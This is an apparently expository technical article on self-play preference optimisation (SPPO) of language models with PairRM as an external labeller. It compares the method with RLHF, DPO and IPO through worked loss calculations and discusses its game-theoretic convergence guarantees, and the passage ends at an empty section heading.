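# Self-play preference optimisation of language models with an external reward model as labeller

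## What preference pairs, labellers and win rates are

Self-play preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts. A separate model, the labeller, picks the better ones, and training makes those more probable and the others less probable. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Developers use these methods late in training, usually on models that can already follow instructions, to get answers that people like more. The term "self-play" comes from game-playing programs, and here it means that the model's answers compete with answers from itself or from an earlier version of itself. Some of the methods have been proved to approach a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no other model beats in more than half of the labeller's comparisons.

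Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced SPPO, a well-known member of the family, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. They ran it for three rounds on two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and researchers call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Sampling twice from a policy usually gives two different answers. Self-play depends on this randomness because it compares the model's answers with each other.

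A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked as the winner and the other as the loser. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The winning answer suggests an apology, a reason and a new date, while the losing one begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." The pair records only which answer ranked higher, so both answers may be good or both may be bad.

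### One score, or a probability for two answers

Labellers come in two kinds. A reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. A preference model reads a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that the first is better. To get from scores to probabilities, most of the field uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

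P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. To train a reward model, developers collect human choices between answers and adjust the model until the formula gives those choices a high probability.

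The formula places all answers on a single scale. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, then A must beat C with probability 0.88. A group's preferences can instead form a cycle, as a small example from Zeng and colleagues shows. One person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, but a preference model can, because it handles each pair separately.

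Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues chose a preference model, PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters and was trained by other researchers on human preference data. They also cite a finding by Munos and colleagues that predicting preferences directly from pairs can be more accurate than going through Bradley–Terry scores. This would be a reason to use a preference model even if circles like the one above turned out to be rare.

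### From human raters to fixed datasets

Christiano and colleagues worked on Atari games and simulated robots. Having a person reward every action would have been "prohibitively expensive", so they showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to supply the reward everywhere else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers kept collecting comparisons during training, and they found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

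In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used the idea to train InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate, and then ranked answers the model had produced. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

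RLHF normally includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen reference policy. This divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference's. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, because a reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it was trained on, and a policy that strays too far may get high scores for poor text.

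Ouyang and colleagues noted that the ranking and training steps could be repeated with answers from the current best policy, though most of their own comparisons came from models that had only imitated the contractors. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week, then used the new policy to collect more comparisons from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, and the dataset gained many more high-quality answers, which the early models had seldom produced. (Bai and colleagues call their scorer a "preference model", but it gives each answer one number, so it is a reward model in the sense above.) Meta's Llama 2 team also worked in rounds. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023),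 they began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept these in the mixture as new ones arrived.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid much of this work. They started from the known result that, for any reward function and any strength of KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Conversely, every policy implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy makes much more probable than the reference policy does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order.

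DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate text during training, so developers can download a public set of preference pairs and train on it. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### Why fresh answers should help

Another model, or an older version of the one being trained, wrote the answers in a downloaded dataset. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case that shows what can go wrong. The reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C. The data contain one pair, in which A beats B. DPO's objective reaches its optimum once B's probability drops to zero, wherever that probability goes, so some of it can end up on C, which nobody has rated. RLHF with the KL penalty would put all the probability on A.

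The obvious fix is to sample new answers from the policy, label them, train on them, and repeat. If the policy has begun to produce C, then C appears among the samples and the labeller can mark it down. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide for open-source developers, argues more generally that new data explore more of the space of possible answers and reduce the mismatch between the policy's answers and those in the training pairs. Both answers in a new pair also get better as the policy improves, so the comparison concerns mistakes that the policy still makes.

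Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested the effect of collecting comparisons on fresh answers at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. One version collected all its comparisons on answers from the starting model. Another switched to answers from an updated policy after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or about every 25,600 comparisons. A third updated after every batch. For the same number of labels, both versions with fresh answers did much better than the first. The paper's headline result, matching with fewer than 20,000 labels what had taken 200,000, comes from a fuller algorithm that also picks out the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, so it should not be credited to fresh answers alone. A large reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and also computed the final win rates.

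In that experiment, as in the weekly rounds at Anthropic, each batch of labels also retrained the reward model that guides the policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the outputs of an early, fairly weak policy, and that its scores can drift away from human preferences as the policy improves. Repeated rounds with human labels corrected the policy and the reward model together. SPPO trains the policy on fresh answers in each of its three rounds but keeps PairRM fixed, so only part of the original case for repeated rounds applies.

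### Why a model does the labelling

The reason is mostly cost. *RLHF Deciphered* calls rounds with human annotators effective but expensive and slow. Wu and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts in each round, with five answers to each. Five answers make ten distinct pairs, so comparing them all takes some 200,000 judgements a round. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for the whole InstructGPT project. A network the size of PairRM can make 200,000 judgements a round without delaying training. Human judgement enters only once, before the first round, through the human comparisons PairRM learned from.

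*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) examined methods that replace human annotators with a strong language model. It concluded that the reported gains may arise partly because the model that supplied the feedback was stronger than the one that wrote the answers the policy first learned to imitate. Better answers to imitate might have brought much of the same improvement. This gives less reason to doubt results from a labeller as small as PairRM than results from any method that uses GPT-4.

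### Three sources of labels

Methods that go by the name of self-play differ in who or what decides the winner.

In SPPO, an external model judges which answer is better. Online AI feedback, a method Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, does the same. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy generates two answers during training, and a prompted language model picks the better one.

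The policy can also label its own answers, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models by Yuan and colleagues. The training then adds no new information about human preferences once self-play begins, and any improvement has to come from the policy judging answers better than it writes them.

Chen and colleagues devised SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which uses no labeller. For each prompt with a human-written answer, SPIN counts that answer as the winner and the policy's answer as the loser, without checking which is better. Zeng and colleagues describe the goal as a policy that performs at the level of the human demonstrations. Once the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, the pairs provide no further training signal, a limit that using an external labeller does not impose in advance.

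Some experiments take both labels and answers from an outside model. Wu and colleagues report that Rosset and colleagues, in Direct Nash Optimization, used GPT-4 to score the policy's answers and also added answers written by GPT-4. A gain in such a run could come from the labels or from the added answers.

### Win rates and benchmarks

"Win rate" refers to two different numbers. The one used in training is the labeller's average probability that an answer beats the policy's own samples for the same prompt. This estimated win rate always averages one half across all the samples, because every win for one sample is a loss for another. It can therefore be used to rank answers within a round but not to measure progress between rounds.

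Researchers usually compare policies by their win rate on a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, a fixed opponent and a judge from outside the training process. The usual choice is AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. A judge built on GPT-4-Turbo compares each of the policy's answers with one written by GPT-4-Turbo, and the raw win rate is the share of prompts on which it prefers the policy's answer. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which uses a regression to adjust for differences in length. This adjustment can raise or lower the win rate. Wu and colleagues report that the original Mistral-7B-Instruct has a raw win rate of 14.7% and an LC win rate of 17.1%. The company Snorkel trained a version of the same model with three rounds of DPO. Its answers are over 60% longer, and its win rate falls from 30.2% raw to 26.4%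 LC.

Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison with a fixed opponent on 500 difficult user queries. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4 scores each answer on its own, so the results are average scores such as 7.5 rather than win rates.

Researchers use the word "reference" for both a model used in training and the text a policy is compared with at evaluation. In Rafailov and colleagues' work, the reference policy is the frozen model from which DPO measures how far the policy has moved, while the "reference summaries" are human-written texts that the policy has to beat at evaluation. In Wu and colleagues' SPPO, the reference policy is the model from the previous round, while the "reference response" is GPT-4-Turbo's answer on AlpacaEval. A 55% win rate against "the reference" could therefore mean that the policy beat its own previous version or that it beat GPT-4-Turbo.

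## How one round of training works

A round of SPPO begins with prompts alone. Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts, without their answers, from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of questions and instructions, and split them into three parts of about 20,000, one for each round. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt at temperature 1, so it drew each token with the probability it assigned to that token. A lower temperature would have favoured the most likely tokens and made the five answers more alike.

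PairRM then compared the answers to each prompt with one another, and averaging these comparisons gave each answer an estimated win rate. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair, while the other three were used only in the comparisons. The policy was then trained on the resulting 20,000 pairs. The updated policy generated the next round's answers and served as the new reference policy.

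### What PairRM computes

PairRM comes from LLM-Blender, a project that ranked the answers of several language models and merged the best. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-Blender* that scoring answers one at a time misses small differences between good answers, and that people also find it hard to rate an answer without another to compare it with. PairRM therefore takes the prompt and both answers as a single input, so the network can relate any word in one answer to any word in the other. It gives each answer a score that is meaningful only within that pair. The difference between the scores expresses the network's confidence that the first answer is better.

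Swapping the two answers can change the result because the network also encodes each word's position in the input. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to make the ranker more consistent, and they ran every pair in both orders when using it. With five answers per prompt, this doubles the number of comparisons from 10 to 20.

The ranker in the 2023 paper learned from automatic measures of how closely an answer resembled a target text, while PairRM, a later version, learned from preferences. According to LLM-Blender's model card, PairRM is built on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large and was trained on six datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, conversations from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and UltraFeedback. The card calls all six human-preference datasets, but GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback,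 so some of GPT-4's preferences reach SPPO through PairRM. PairRM was probably also trained on many of SPPO's prompts, since they come from UltraFeedback too.

PairRM agreed with human judgements of MT-Bench answers 59% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for random guessing. It accepts at most 412 tokens of each answer, roughly 300 words, and chat models often write more than that.

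Wu and colleagues turn PairRM's score difference for two answers, s(y, y′), into a probability:

P(y beats y′) = exp(s(y, y′)) / (1 + exp(s(y, y′)))

PairRM converts the score s(A, B) into a preference probability using the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. With a reward model that scores each response separately, s(A, C) would equal s(A, B) + s(B, C). PairRM computes s(A, C) directly from texts A and C, so this equality need not hold.

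### From comparisons to a preference pair

This example uses three answers instead of five and assumes that PairRM gives P(A beats B) = 0.8, P(A beats C) = 0.7 and P(B beats C) = 0.6. These probabilities are invented, and the calculations below apply the published formulas to them. No reward model could produce all three, because P(A beats B) = 0.8 and P(B beats C) = 0.6 would require P(A beats C) to be 0.86, not 0.7.

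Each answer is itself one of the policy's samples, so its estimated win rate includes a comparison with itself, which counts as 0.5.

| Answer | against A | against B | against C | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.433 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.400 |

A and C form the pair. B beats C more often than not, but it loses to A more heavily than C does, so B and C end up close together.

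Counting an answer's comparison with itself as half a win pulls every win rate towards one half. Among five answers, one that is certain to beat the other four gets 4.5/5, or 0.9, and one that is certain to lose to them gets 0.1. With or without the self-comparison, five samples give only a rough estimate of an answer's win rate against everything the policy might write.

### Three losses in one notation

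The loss is the number that training tries to make small. To compare the losses of SPPO, DPO and a related method called IPO, let r(y) be the log-ratio of an answer y, which is the logarithm of the policy's current probability for y divided by the reference policy's. Every log-ratio is zero when the round starts. It is positive for an answer that training has made more probable and negative for one that training has made less probable. Write w for the winner, l for the loser, p(y) for the estimated win rate, and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). For a single pair the losses are:

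SPPO: [r(w) − η(p(w) − ½)]² + [r(l) − η(p(l) − ½)]²

DPO: −log σ(β[r(w) − r(l)])

IPO: [r(w) − r(l) − 1/(2β)]²

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) was designed as an alternative to DPO. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the methods in the company's training library TRL, the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO amplifies near-certain preferences, which weakens the pull towards the reference policy and causes overfitting. If one answer always wins, DPO's loss keeps shrinking however large the gap between r(w) and r(l) becomes, whereas IPO sets a finite target for the gap, which is 5 when β is 0.1.

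The developer chooses the constants η and β, which are reciprocals of each other. Wu and colleagues set η to 1000, and Hugging Face accordingly lists SPPO with a β of 0.001. For DPO, β is typically between 0.1 and 0.5, according to PyTorch's *DPOLoss* documentation.

In the DPO and IPO losses, r(w) and r(l) appear only as a difference, so subtracting 10 from both does not change the loss. SPPO's loss instead has a separate target for each answer, η(p(y) − ½). In the example, where η is 1000, A's target is 1000 × 0.167 ≈ +167 and C's is 1000 × (−0.1) = −100.

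### Does the winner become more probable?

Training with DPO or IPO may not make the winning answer more probable. The winning and losing answers respond to the same prompt and often share much of their wording, and the same network parameters produce both, so training that makes the loser less probable can also make the winner less probable. The loss still improves as long as the loser's probability falls further. The lost probability can then go to answers outside the pair, as in Zeng and colleagues' toy case. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO raises the winner's likelihood and lowers the loser's, and that losses based only on the gap between the two do not easily achieve this.

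Other methods address the same problem by adding a term to the loss. Hugging Face describes noise contrastive alignment, which adds a term for each answer's absolute likelihood to prevent a "likelihood collapse" under purely relative losses. Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, a method for tasks with checkable answers, adds an ordinary imitation loss on the winner, which was key to getting the model to generate the winning solutions.

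A fall in the winning answer's probability can also be harmless. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation describes a loss that deliberately lowers the probability of both answers, for cases where the model is already better than the winners in its data. This exception hardly applies to SPPO, where the winner is the best of five answers from the policy itself.

How well the separate targets keep the winner from becoming less probable depends on the pair. The table below gives the three losses, with β at 0.1 for DPO and IPO, in three situations: at the start of the round, after the winner has gained a little probability and the loser has lost a little, and after both have become much less probable. The last column is for a different prompt, which has four equally good answers that each beat a bad fifth one with probability 0.875. The winner there has an estimated win rate of 0.575 and the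 loser 0.2, so their targets are +75 and −300.

| r(w) and r(l) | DPO | IPO | SPPO, A and C | SPPO, one bad answer in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.693 | 25 | 37,778 | 95,625 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.598 | 9 | 37,246 | 94,877 |
| −10 and −12 | 0.598 | 9 | 38,955 | 90,169 |

DPO and IPO each have the same loss in the second and third rows, because the gap is 2 in both. For A and C, SPPO's loss rises when both answers fall, as it should. For the prompt with one bad answer, SPPO's loss decreases when both answers fall, and by more than when the winner gains. The loser's target is four times as far away as the winner's, so lowering both answers by about the same amount brings the pair closer to its targets overall.

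SPPO's loss is still lowest when the winner reaches +75, so a long enough run on that pair would eventually bring the winner up, but a short run might not. The protection is therefore weakest for prompts where the policy usually writes decent answers but occasionally writes a terrible one.

### How far away the targets are

A log-ratio of +167 multiplies an answer's probability by about 10⁷². A long answer can have room for such an increase because any particular long answer is extremely improbable. If an answer has 400 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a log-probability of about −277. Adding 167 raises this to about −110, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76 per token. For a losing answer of the same length, a target log-ratio of −100 lowers the probability per token from 0.5 to 0.39. But an answer of only 100 tokens starts at about −69, so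 training can never reach a target of +167, which would require a probability greater than 1.

Impossible targets are a product of an approximation. SPPO imitates a rule from game theory, multiplicative weights, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η p(y)) and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Wu and colleagues replaced log Z with η/2, which is where the ½ in the loss comes from. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, note that this value originally came from assuming random preferences. (This is not the Chen of SPIN.)

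The substitution makes a large difference in the example. If A, B and C were the only possible answers and equally likely at the start, the exact rule would move practically all the probability to A. This would triple A's probability, so its log-ratio would be log 3, or +1.1, while C's would be −266. The gap between them is 267, the same as with SPPO's targets of +167 and −100, but most of SPPO's gap comes from raising A. At least in this small case, the strong upward push on the winner comes from the approximation.

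Training stops long before the policy could reach such targets. The model card for Wu and colleagues' *Mistral7B PairRM SPPO* gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a schedule of 18 passes through the data, stopped after the first. With eight pairs on each of eight processors, one pass through 20,000 pairs takes about 313 updates. The schedule also raises the learning rate gradually over its first tenth, or 1.8 passes. If the warm-up followed the plan, the learning rate was still rising when training ended, at a little over half its nominal value. So few small updates are very unlikely to produce a log-ratio anywhere near 167.

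### The likeness to policy gradient

Chen and colleagues write out the gradient of SPPO's loss. For one answer it is

2 × [r(y) − target] × (gradient of log π(y))

where π(y) is the policy's current probability for the answer, and the last factor is the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that the answer's log-probability rises fastest. Each training step goes against the gradient of the loss. On the first step r(y) is zero, so A gets an upward push of weight 333 and C a downward push of weight 200. By the time A's log-ratio has reached 10, which makes A about 22,000 times as probable as before, its weight has dropped only to 313. With targets this distant, the weights hardly change during the round. Each answer gets a push nearly proportional to its estimated win rate minus one half.

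That is very close to policy gradient, a standard method of reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, REINFORCE, the policy samples an answer and receives a reward. The reward minus a fixed baseline gives the size and direction of the push on the answer's log-probability. If the reward is the estimated win rate and the baseline is ½, the push is +0.167 for A and −0.1 for C. Multiplying both by 2η, or 2000, gives SPPO's pushes of 333 up and 200 down.

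Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) derive the correspondence in general in *RSPO*, for answers sampled from the current policy. The baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average, and the reduction is greatest when the baseline equals the average reward. Tang and colleagues keep the baseline at ½ because an average calculated from a small batch would be unreliable. The r(y) term in the gradient acts as a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that started the round. Its strength relative to the win rate is 1/η, so the penalty is weak at η = 1000.

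SPPO as Wu and colleagues ran it matches this only roughly. It samples all its answers from the policy at the start of the round, which is slightly out of date after the first update. The loss also uses only the best and worst answers, so it leaves out B. B's target would have been −67, so a policy gradient over all three answers would push B down as well.

Like SPPO, IPO can be interpreted as a policy gradient method. According to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), if the policy generates its pairs as it trains, the gradient of IPO's loss on each pair matches a policy gradient that uses each answer as the baseline for the other, apart from a constant factor and a cap on large values. SPPO uses a fixed baseline of ½ instead.

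The absolute size of weights like 333 matters less than it seems, because RMSProp, which the model card lists as the optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent magnitude. If every weight in every batch doubled, the steps would stay almost the same. So while the targets are far off, a round with η = 1000 should go much like one with η = 2000.

The relative sizes of the targets do matter. A pair with win rates of 0.9 and 0.1 has targets of +400 and −400, so it affects the direction of a step far more than A and C do. Chen and colleagues criticise SPPO for this. If PairRM gives extreme win rates to two answers that say practically the same thing, the step changes the policy a lot because of a difference that may be noise.

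### The same pairs in iterative DPO

Iterative DPO can use the same prompts, draw five samples, label them with PairRM and keep the same two answers. Snorkel's DPO run on Mistral-7B-Instruct used PairRM in this way. In training, however, the DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers. A and C, with win rates of 0.667 and 0.400, would produce the same loss if their win rates were 0.9 and 0.1.

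DPO's push also fades as the gap between the two answers, r(w) − r(l), grows. Its weight on each answer is β × σ(−β × gap). With β at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05 and falls below 0.005 once the gap reaches 30. If r were +15 for A and −15 for C at that point, SPPO would still push A with 91% of its original weight and C with 85%. DPO therefore shifts its weight to the pairs it has not yet put in the right order, while SPPO still pushes hardest on the pairs with the largest margins.

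Which approach is better depends on the labeller. SPPO uses the difference between a PairRM probability of 0.9 and one of 0.6, which DPO ignores. That is useful if the higher probability reflects a bigger difference in quality, but if PairRM is just overconfident, treating all pairs alike is safer.

TRL's version of SPPO also ignores estimated win rates. Hugging Face calls it "sppo_hard" because it sets every winner's probability of winning to 1 and every loser's to 0. With β at 0.001, the targets are +500 for every winner and −500 for every loser, so the upward push on the winner starts out exactly as strong as the downward push on the loser, as in DPO. Until the log-ratios become a sizeable fraction of 500, the loss depends almost entirely on the gap between them, and the separate targets have little effect. Hugging Face offers these settings as a way to reproduce the SPPO paper, but Wu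 and colleagues trained on PairRM's estimated win rates, so an experiment with "sppo_hard" tests a different method.

### Starting the next round

After training on the pairs for one pass, the policy generates five answers to each of the next 20,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the policy becomes the new reference policy, so all log-ratios reset to zero.

Later users have changed the setting of one pass per round. verl's *Recipe*, an implementation by Yuhao Yang and Chenyang Zhao for an open-source training library, applies SPPO to mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. In the library's own evaluation, the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 46.6 to 65.6 after 20 passes.

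Because the reference policy is replaced each round, SPPO's loss weakly penalises distance from the previous round's policy but not from the original model. Tang and colleagues warn that over several rounds the policy can move far from the original model, towards answers that PairRM may misjudge.

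## What the mathematics guarantees

The theorem behind SPPO concerns a two-player constant-sum game between language models. Both models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the labeller's probability that its answer beats the other's. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one model can gain only what the other loses.

### The preference game

A policy's win rate against another policy is the probability that the labeller prefers its answer, averaged over prompts and both policies' answers. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can raise its win rate by switching policies. Both players have the same options and the same payoffs, so there is always an equilibrium in which they use the same policy. No other policy beats this one more than half the time. Wu and colleagues also call this policy the von Neumann winner.

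If one answer beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no two answers tie, this is the only case in which the policy always gives the same answer. If there are no ties and no such answer exists, the policy randomises among at least three answers.

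Rock–paper–scissors is the simplest example of a preference cycle, which no single scale of scores can represent. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the labeller always prefers paper to rock, rock to scissors and scissors to paper. A policy that maximises a score settles on one answer, and another answer beats it every time. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, so every opponent wins exactly half of its comparisons against it.

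Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium with the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. A policy that always answers "rock" has a gap of 1, because paper always beats it. At equilibrium the gap is 0.

### The update rule and the SPPO loss

Multiplicative weights, the rule that SPPO imitates, is a method for solving such games that Freund and Schapire analysed in 1999. In round t, the rule is

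π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η p_t(y)) / Z_t

where p_t(y) is the win rate of answer y against the current policy, η sets the size of the step, and Z_t is that round's value of the constant Z. Here is one step from a policy that favours rock, with η = 1:

| Answer | Old probability | Win rate | exp(win rate) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.500 | 0.45 | 1.568 | 0.473 |
| Paper | 0.300 | 0.65 | 1.916 | 0.347 |
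| Scissors | 0.200 | 0.40 | 1.492 | 0.180 |

Paper meets rock half the time and wins, and it meets itself 30% of the time and ties. A tie counts as half a win, so paper's win rate is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z_t. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a target for each answer separately:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η p_t(y) − log Z_t

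The SPPO loss is the squared difference between the two sides, with η/2 in place of log Z_t. The two values are close in the example, where η = 1, log Z_t is 0.505 and η/2 is 0.5. But with η = 1000, log Z_t would be about 649 and η/2 would be 500.

Wu and colleagues derive η/2 as an approximation of log Z_t by assuming that a fair coin flip decides each preference. They also work out the opposite case, in which the labeller ranks all answers in a strict order and log Z_t is about 0.54 when η is 1, but about 993 when η is 1000. They chose η/2 partly because irregular human preferences had motivated the method, and they suggest that developers could tune the constant. The coin-flip derivation also holds η fixed while the number of sampled answers grows without limit. With only five answers and η = 1000, log Z_t is close to η times the highest win rate among the five, for any set of preferences.

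### The latest policy circles while the average settles

Repeating the exact update with η = 1 gives the following policies:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Strongest reply | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Paper | 65% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.24 | Scissors | 69% |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.63 | Rock | 74% |
| 23 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Paper | 78% |
| Average of all 24 policies | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.35 | Rock | 52% |

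As paper becomes common, scissors starts to win more, and then rock does. After 23 updates the policy has completed one cycle and is easier to beat than at the start. This happens because each exact update changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy by log Z_t − η/2, which in this game is positive at every policy except the equilibrium itself, so the policy moves further away.

The average behaves better because the policy's excesses in one direction cancel those in another. A general argument starts from the logarithmic form of the update. Adding it up over T rounds shows how much probability an answer has gained. An answer that kept beating the policies would keep gaining, but its probability cannot exceed 1, so its average win rate cannot stay far above one half. With c for minus the logarithm of the answer's starting probability, the bound is

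average win rate of y ≤ ½ + c/(ηT) + η/8

The last term comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which limits how far log Z_t can exceed η/2. The bound is smallest when η = √(8c/T), where it equals ½ + √(c/(2T)).

### The theorem and the published runs

Wu and colleagues use Freund and Schapire's theorem to prove the same kind of result. If η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the averaged policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as well. The constant in their result depends on the starting policy's log-probabilities, and they describe it as large.

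The 400-token answer from the previous section, with a probability of 0.5 per token, has c = 277. For that answer, the bound above falls below 100% only after 554 rounds and reaches 55% after about 55,000. Training might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no useful bound for a run of three rounds. With η = 1000, the last term of the bound is 125, so no number of rounds would make the bound useful.

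The published runs also depart from the theorem's other conditions:

| | Theorem | SPPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Exact for every prompt and answer | One pass over about 20,000 pairs |
| log Z_t | Exact | η/2 |
| Win rates | Against the whole policy | Against five samples |
| Step size η | Proportional to 1/√T | 1000 |
| Policy covered | Average over all rounds | Latest checkpoint |

The first row covers the assumption that Wu and colleagues call realisability: some setting of the network's parameters reproduces each exact update. They add that the generated data must cover the space of inputs well. The starting policy must also give every possible answer some probability, which any ordinary language model does.

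Using the averaged policy would mean keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues consider this unrealistic in practice (*Direct Nash Optimization*, 2024). In theory, the choice of checkpoint can matter a great deal. With exact updates and η = 1000, the rock–paper–scissors policy would almost always answer with paper after the first round, scissors after the second and third, and rock after the fourth. Real SPPO rounds move the policy much less, which makes such jumps unlikely but also means that the runs do not follow the update in the theorem.

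Even a perfect solution would be an equilibrium of PairRM's preferences, which differ from people's. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) studies how much such errors can affect the result. Its methods leave the language model unchanged, sample many answers from it, and use an imperfect labeller to compute an equilibrium among them. The resulting gap, measured by the true preferences, is at most 3 × ε × C. Here ε is the labeller's typical error (the root mean square, on pairs from the original policy), and C is a measure of coverage that equals one divided by the probability of the rarest answer.

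If three possible answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C is 5. A labeller with a typical error of 5 percentage points then gives a bound of 0.75, so the strongest opponent might still win almost 88% of the time. Even with only three answers, the guarantee also needs about 74 samples. For real language models, C is extremely large. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can avoid depending on ε × C in the worst case, because a labeller with a small average error may be badly wrong about answers that the original policy seldom gives. Their result does not directly cover SPPO, but SPPO's training also makes some rare answers more common.

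### Beating the previous policy

Rosset and colleagues offer a guarantee for the latest policy in direct Nash optimisation (DNO). The exact multiplicative-weights update is also the policy that maximises

win rate against π_t − λ × KL divergence from π_t

where λ corresponds to 1/η in SPPO. The old policy scores exactly one half, because it ties with itself and has no divergence from itself. The best policy must score at least as much, so its win rate against the old one is at least ½ + λ × KL. In the example, the first update guarantees a win rate of 50.5%, and the actual figure is 51.0%.

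DNO only approximates this update. Rosset and colleagues bound the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact one, and this bound is inversely proportional to the number of training pairs. The bound is larger when the pairs rarely include the answers on which the two policies differ.

Beating each predecessor does not imply steady progress. In the table above, every policy beats the one before it, but the policy after 15 updates wins only 45% of its comparisons with the starting policy. Every policy in the table wins exactly 50% against a fixed opponent that gives the three answers equally often, so a benchmark using that opponent would show no change, even with the labeller as judge.

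A reward model would rule this out because it scores answers on a single scale. Answers with higher scores always have higher win rates, so each exact update shifts probability towards them and the policy's win rate cannot fall against any fixed opponent. The proof covers only the labeller's preferences, so the win rate could still fall on a benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, which may mark down what the labeller rewards.

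### Methods whose latest policy converges

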